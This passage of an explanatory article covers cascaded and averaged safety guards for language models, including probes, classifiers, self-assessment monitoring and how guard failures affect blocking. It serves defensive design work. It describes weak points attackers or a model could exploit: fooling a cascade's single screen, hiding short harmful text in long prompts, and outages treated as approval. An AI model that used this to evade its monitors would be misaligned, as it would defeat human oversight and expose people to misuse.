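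The next step was to add a screen about a third the size of the main classifier. The screen sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute for each request it handles, the screen uses about 0.33 units per request and the second stage averages 0.10 across all requests, so the screen accounts for about 77% of the total. Reducing the screen's compute was therefore the best way to save more.

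The final version uses a linear probe as its screen. The probe reuses activations that the protected model has already computed, so it costs almost nothing to run. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The system then combines their log odds:

final score = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier

This is a cascade followed by an average. The probe can release an exchange by itself, but the classifier's score is always averaged with the probe's. For example, suppose the probe escalates exchanges to the classifier at log odds of −2 or higher, and the system blocks when the final score exceeds 0. If the probe's log odds are −2, the system blocks the exchange only if the classifier's are above about 2.4, which is a probability of 92%. If the probe's log odds are 2, the system blocks the exchange unless the classifier's are below about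 −2.4.

| System | Computation, relative to the earlier system | Serious weaknesses found per million attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

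In a month-long trial on real traffic, without applying the blocks to users, Cunningham and colleagues found that the final system would have refused about one request in 2,000, or fewer than 1% of those that the probe escalated. This rate was slightly higher than for the two previous designs, but the final system used roughly 8 and 40 times less computation than they did. The last three weakness rates are based on only two, five and one discoveries, so their order is uncertain. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a single method that got the final system to answer all eight test questions in detail.

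The probe and the classifier also worked well together because their errors differed. On recorded attacks, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's and classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either alone, at the same refusal rate on a public set of conversations. The researchers chose the weights for these comparisons on the test data, which somewhat inflates the results, although equal weights did nearly as well.

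### Gemini's two-threshold cascade

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied guards against cyberattack requests to Gemini, Google's language model. In their cascade, a probe scores each request against two thresholds. It releases requests that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the higher one, and leaves the rest for a separate language model to decide.

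This lets the cheap guard block as well as release, so the second stage no longer limits false refusals. Suppose 5% of harmful requests score below the lower threshold, 70% above the higher one and 25% in between. For harmless requests, let the shares be 95%, 0.1% and 4.9%. If the language model catches 80% of harm and wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests, the results are

harm caught: 70% + 0.80 · 25% = 90%

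harmless refused: 0.1% + 0.02 · 4.9% = 0.2%

If the language model had to confirm every block, the cascade would catch only 76% of the harm and refuse 0.1% of harmless requests. Letting the probe alone block its clearest cases catches more harm here, but the language model then can't correct the probe's most confident mistakes.

The table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model that worked best as a second stage.

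| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests disguised by an automated attacker missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| Weighted error | 2.04% | 2.64% |

The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. A cascade that sent about 8% of requests to Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Sending more than the best share of requests to Flash made the results worse. The error bars were wide, so the ranking is uncertain.

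The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, a weighting Kramár and colleagues chose because real attacks are rare. The weighted error can therefore be 2.64% even when the guards miss more than 40% of the disguised requests. They say their methods don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the guards. The findings informed the probes that Google deployed with Gemini.

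### Veto and averaging inside one guard

A guard that reads a long text also has to combine its own scores for individual tokens. Averaging them can hide a short harmful passage, while using the highest score lets one token block the whole text. In the Gemini tests, which included prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens, different ways of combining the scores gave very different results.

| Probe and how it combines token scores | Long attack requests missed | Harmless long requests flagged |
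|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over the text | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Probe that adds the highest scores from 20 internal detectors | 0% | 82.1% |
| Selected probe, highest average over a ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The probes in the last two rows differ from the linear ones in other ways, and each has its own threshold. But the first two rows use the same basic probe, and changing how it combines scores almost eliminated the misses while raising false alarms 27-fold. A cascade that screened with the first probe at its threshold would miss at least 99.1% of the long attack requests, even with a perfect judge.

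Cunningham and colleagues had a similar problem when a guard checks an answer as the model writes it. One flag at any point stops the answer, which amounts to an any-block rule over time. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of one in a million per token would stop about 0.2% of 2,000-token answers. The researchers therefore trained their probe on averages over 16 tokens, which keeps a single odd token from triggering a block.

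### Practice in autumn 2026

Anthropic still used a cascade in September 2026. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a probe screens all traffic and escalates anything it flags as related to cybersecurity. A trained classifier's verdict, combined with the probe's, then determines whether to block it. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users.

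Detecting a whole topic is easier than detecting attacks, so a topic screen should miss less, but it sends more harmless traffic to the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar design at OpenAI, where a fast classifier checks whether content concerns biology before one that uses more compute examines it.

On most interfaces, Anthropic now also has a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer blocked requests. A false alarm then gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of none, which makes a stricter threshold easier to accept. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, an earlier version, it said that its conservatively tuned safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of requests in the Constitutional Classifiers++ trial, because a session can contain many requests and the new safeguards cover more topics.

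False alarms remained a problem, so in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The safeguards still blocked work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could also be used to cause harm. In cybersecurity, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless uses. In November 2026, Anthropic kept the same division between a guarded public model and a version for vetted organizations (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

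OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests that attacked the model without its production safeguards. It describes the tests as measuring only one layer of protection, to which the deployed system adds classifiers and other safeguards. The results don't measure the complete system's refusal rate or security, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's study shows why nobody can reliably calculate those from separate tests. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's external use of tools for signs that the model itself is misbehaving.

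Another recent layer is the model's own assessment of its conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, add a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, and the model returns a safety assessment with a priority for human review. With Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate would mean 10,000 false flags per million harmless conversations, which is easier to accept for a review queue than for automatic blocking.

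These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't show how often both miss the same harm. A model that has just answered a harmful request may repeat its mistake when it assesses the conversation. But Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, which suggests that at least some of its errors differ from theirs.

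### Which guard gains power

A guard may fail by flagging everything or by flagging nothing, and which failure is worse depends on how the guards are combined. The table uses the five independent guards and the simple cascade from earlier. Each cell gives the share of harm caught, then the share of harmless requests refused.

| Arrangement | All guards working | One guard flags everything | One guard flags nothing |
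|---|---|---|---|
| Any guard blocks | 99.97%, 9.6% | 100%, 100% | 99.8%, 7.8% |
| Three of five must flag | 94%, 0.008% | 97%, 0.23% | 82%, 0.003% |
| All five must flag | 33%, almost 0% | 41%, almost 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Cascade, fault in the screen | 78%, 0.1% | 80%, 2% | 0%, 0% |
| Cascade, fault in the judge | 78%, 0.1% | 98%, 5% | 0%, 0% |

Under an any-block rule, one guard that stops flagging does little harm to the system, but one that flags everything shuts down the service. In the simple cascade, a stage that flags everything leaves the decision to the other stage, while one that flags nothing lets all harmful outputs through. An attacker who can fool a single guard can therefore get past the cascade by fooling either stage, whereas under an any-block rule the other four guards can still block the output.

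A quorum limits the damage from guards that flag nothing or flag everything, but this protection weakens as more guards fail. With a quorum of three, two guards that flag nothing reduce the share of harm caught to 51%, and two that flag everything raise false refusals to 5.9%. Averaging also limits each guard's influence if scores are bounded. With five guards and a threshold of 0.5, if one faulty guard always returns 0, the other four must average 0.625 to block an output, compared with 0.375 if it always returns 1.

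The newer cascades give their second stage less power to release harmful requests. In the Gemini design, the language model can't release a request that the probe has blocked. In Constitutional Classifiers++, the probe's score still counts after escalation, although an extremely low log-odds score from the classifier could outweigh it. In both designs, the probe can release a request on its own, so its failures are the most serious.

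Guards can also time out or crash without returning a verdict. If the system treats a missing verdict as approval, harmful outputs can get through during an outage. If it treats a missing verdict as a flag, an outage under an any-block rule stops the service. Falling back to a weaker model makes the second choice less disruptive, because users still get an answer while the guard is down.
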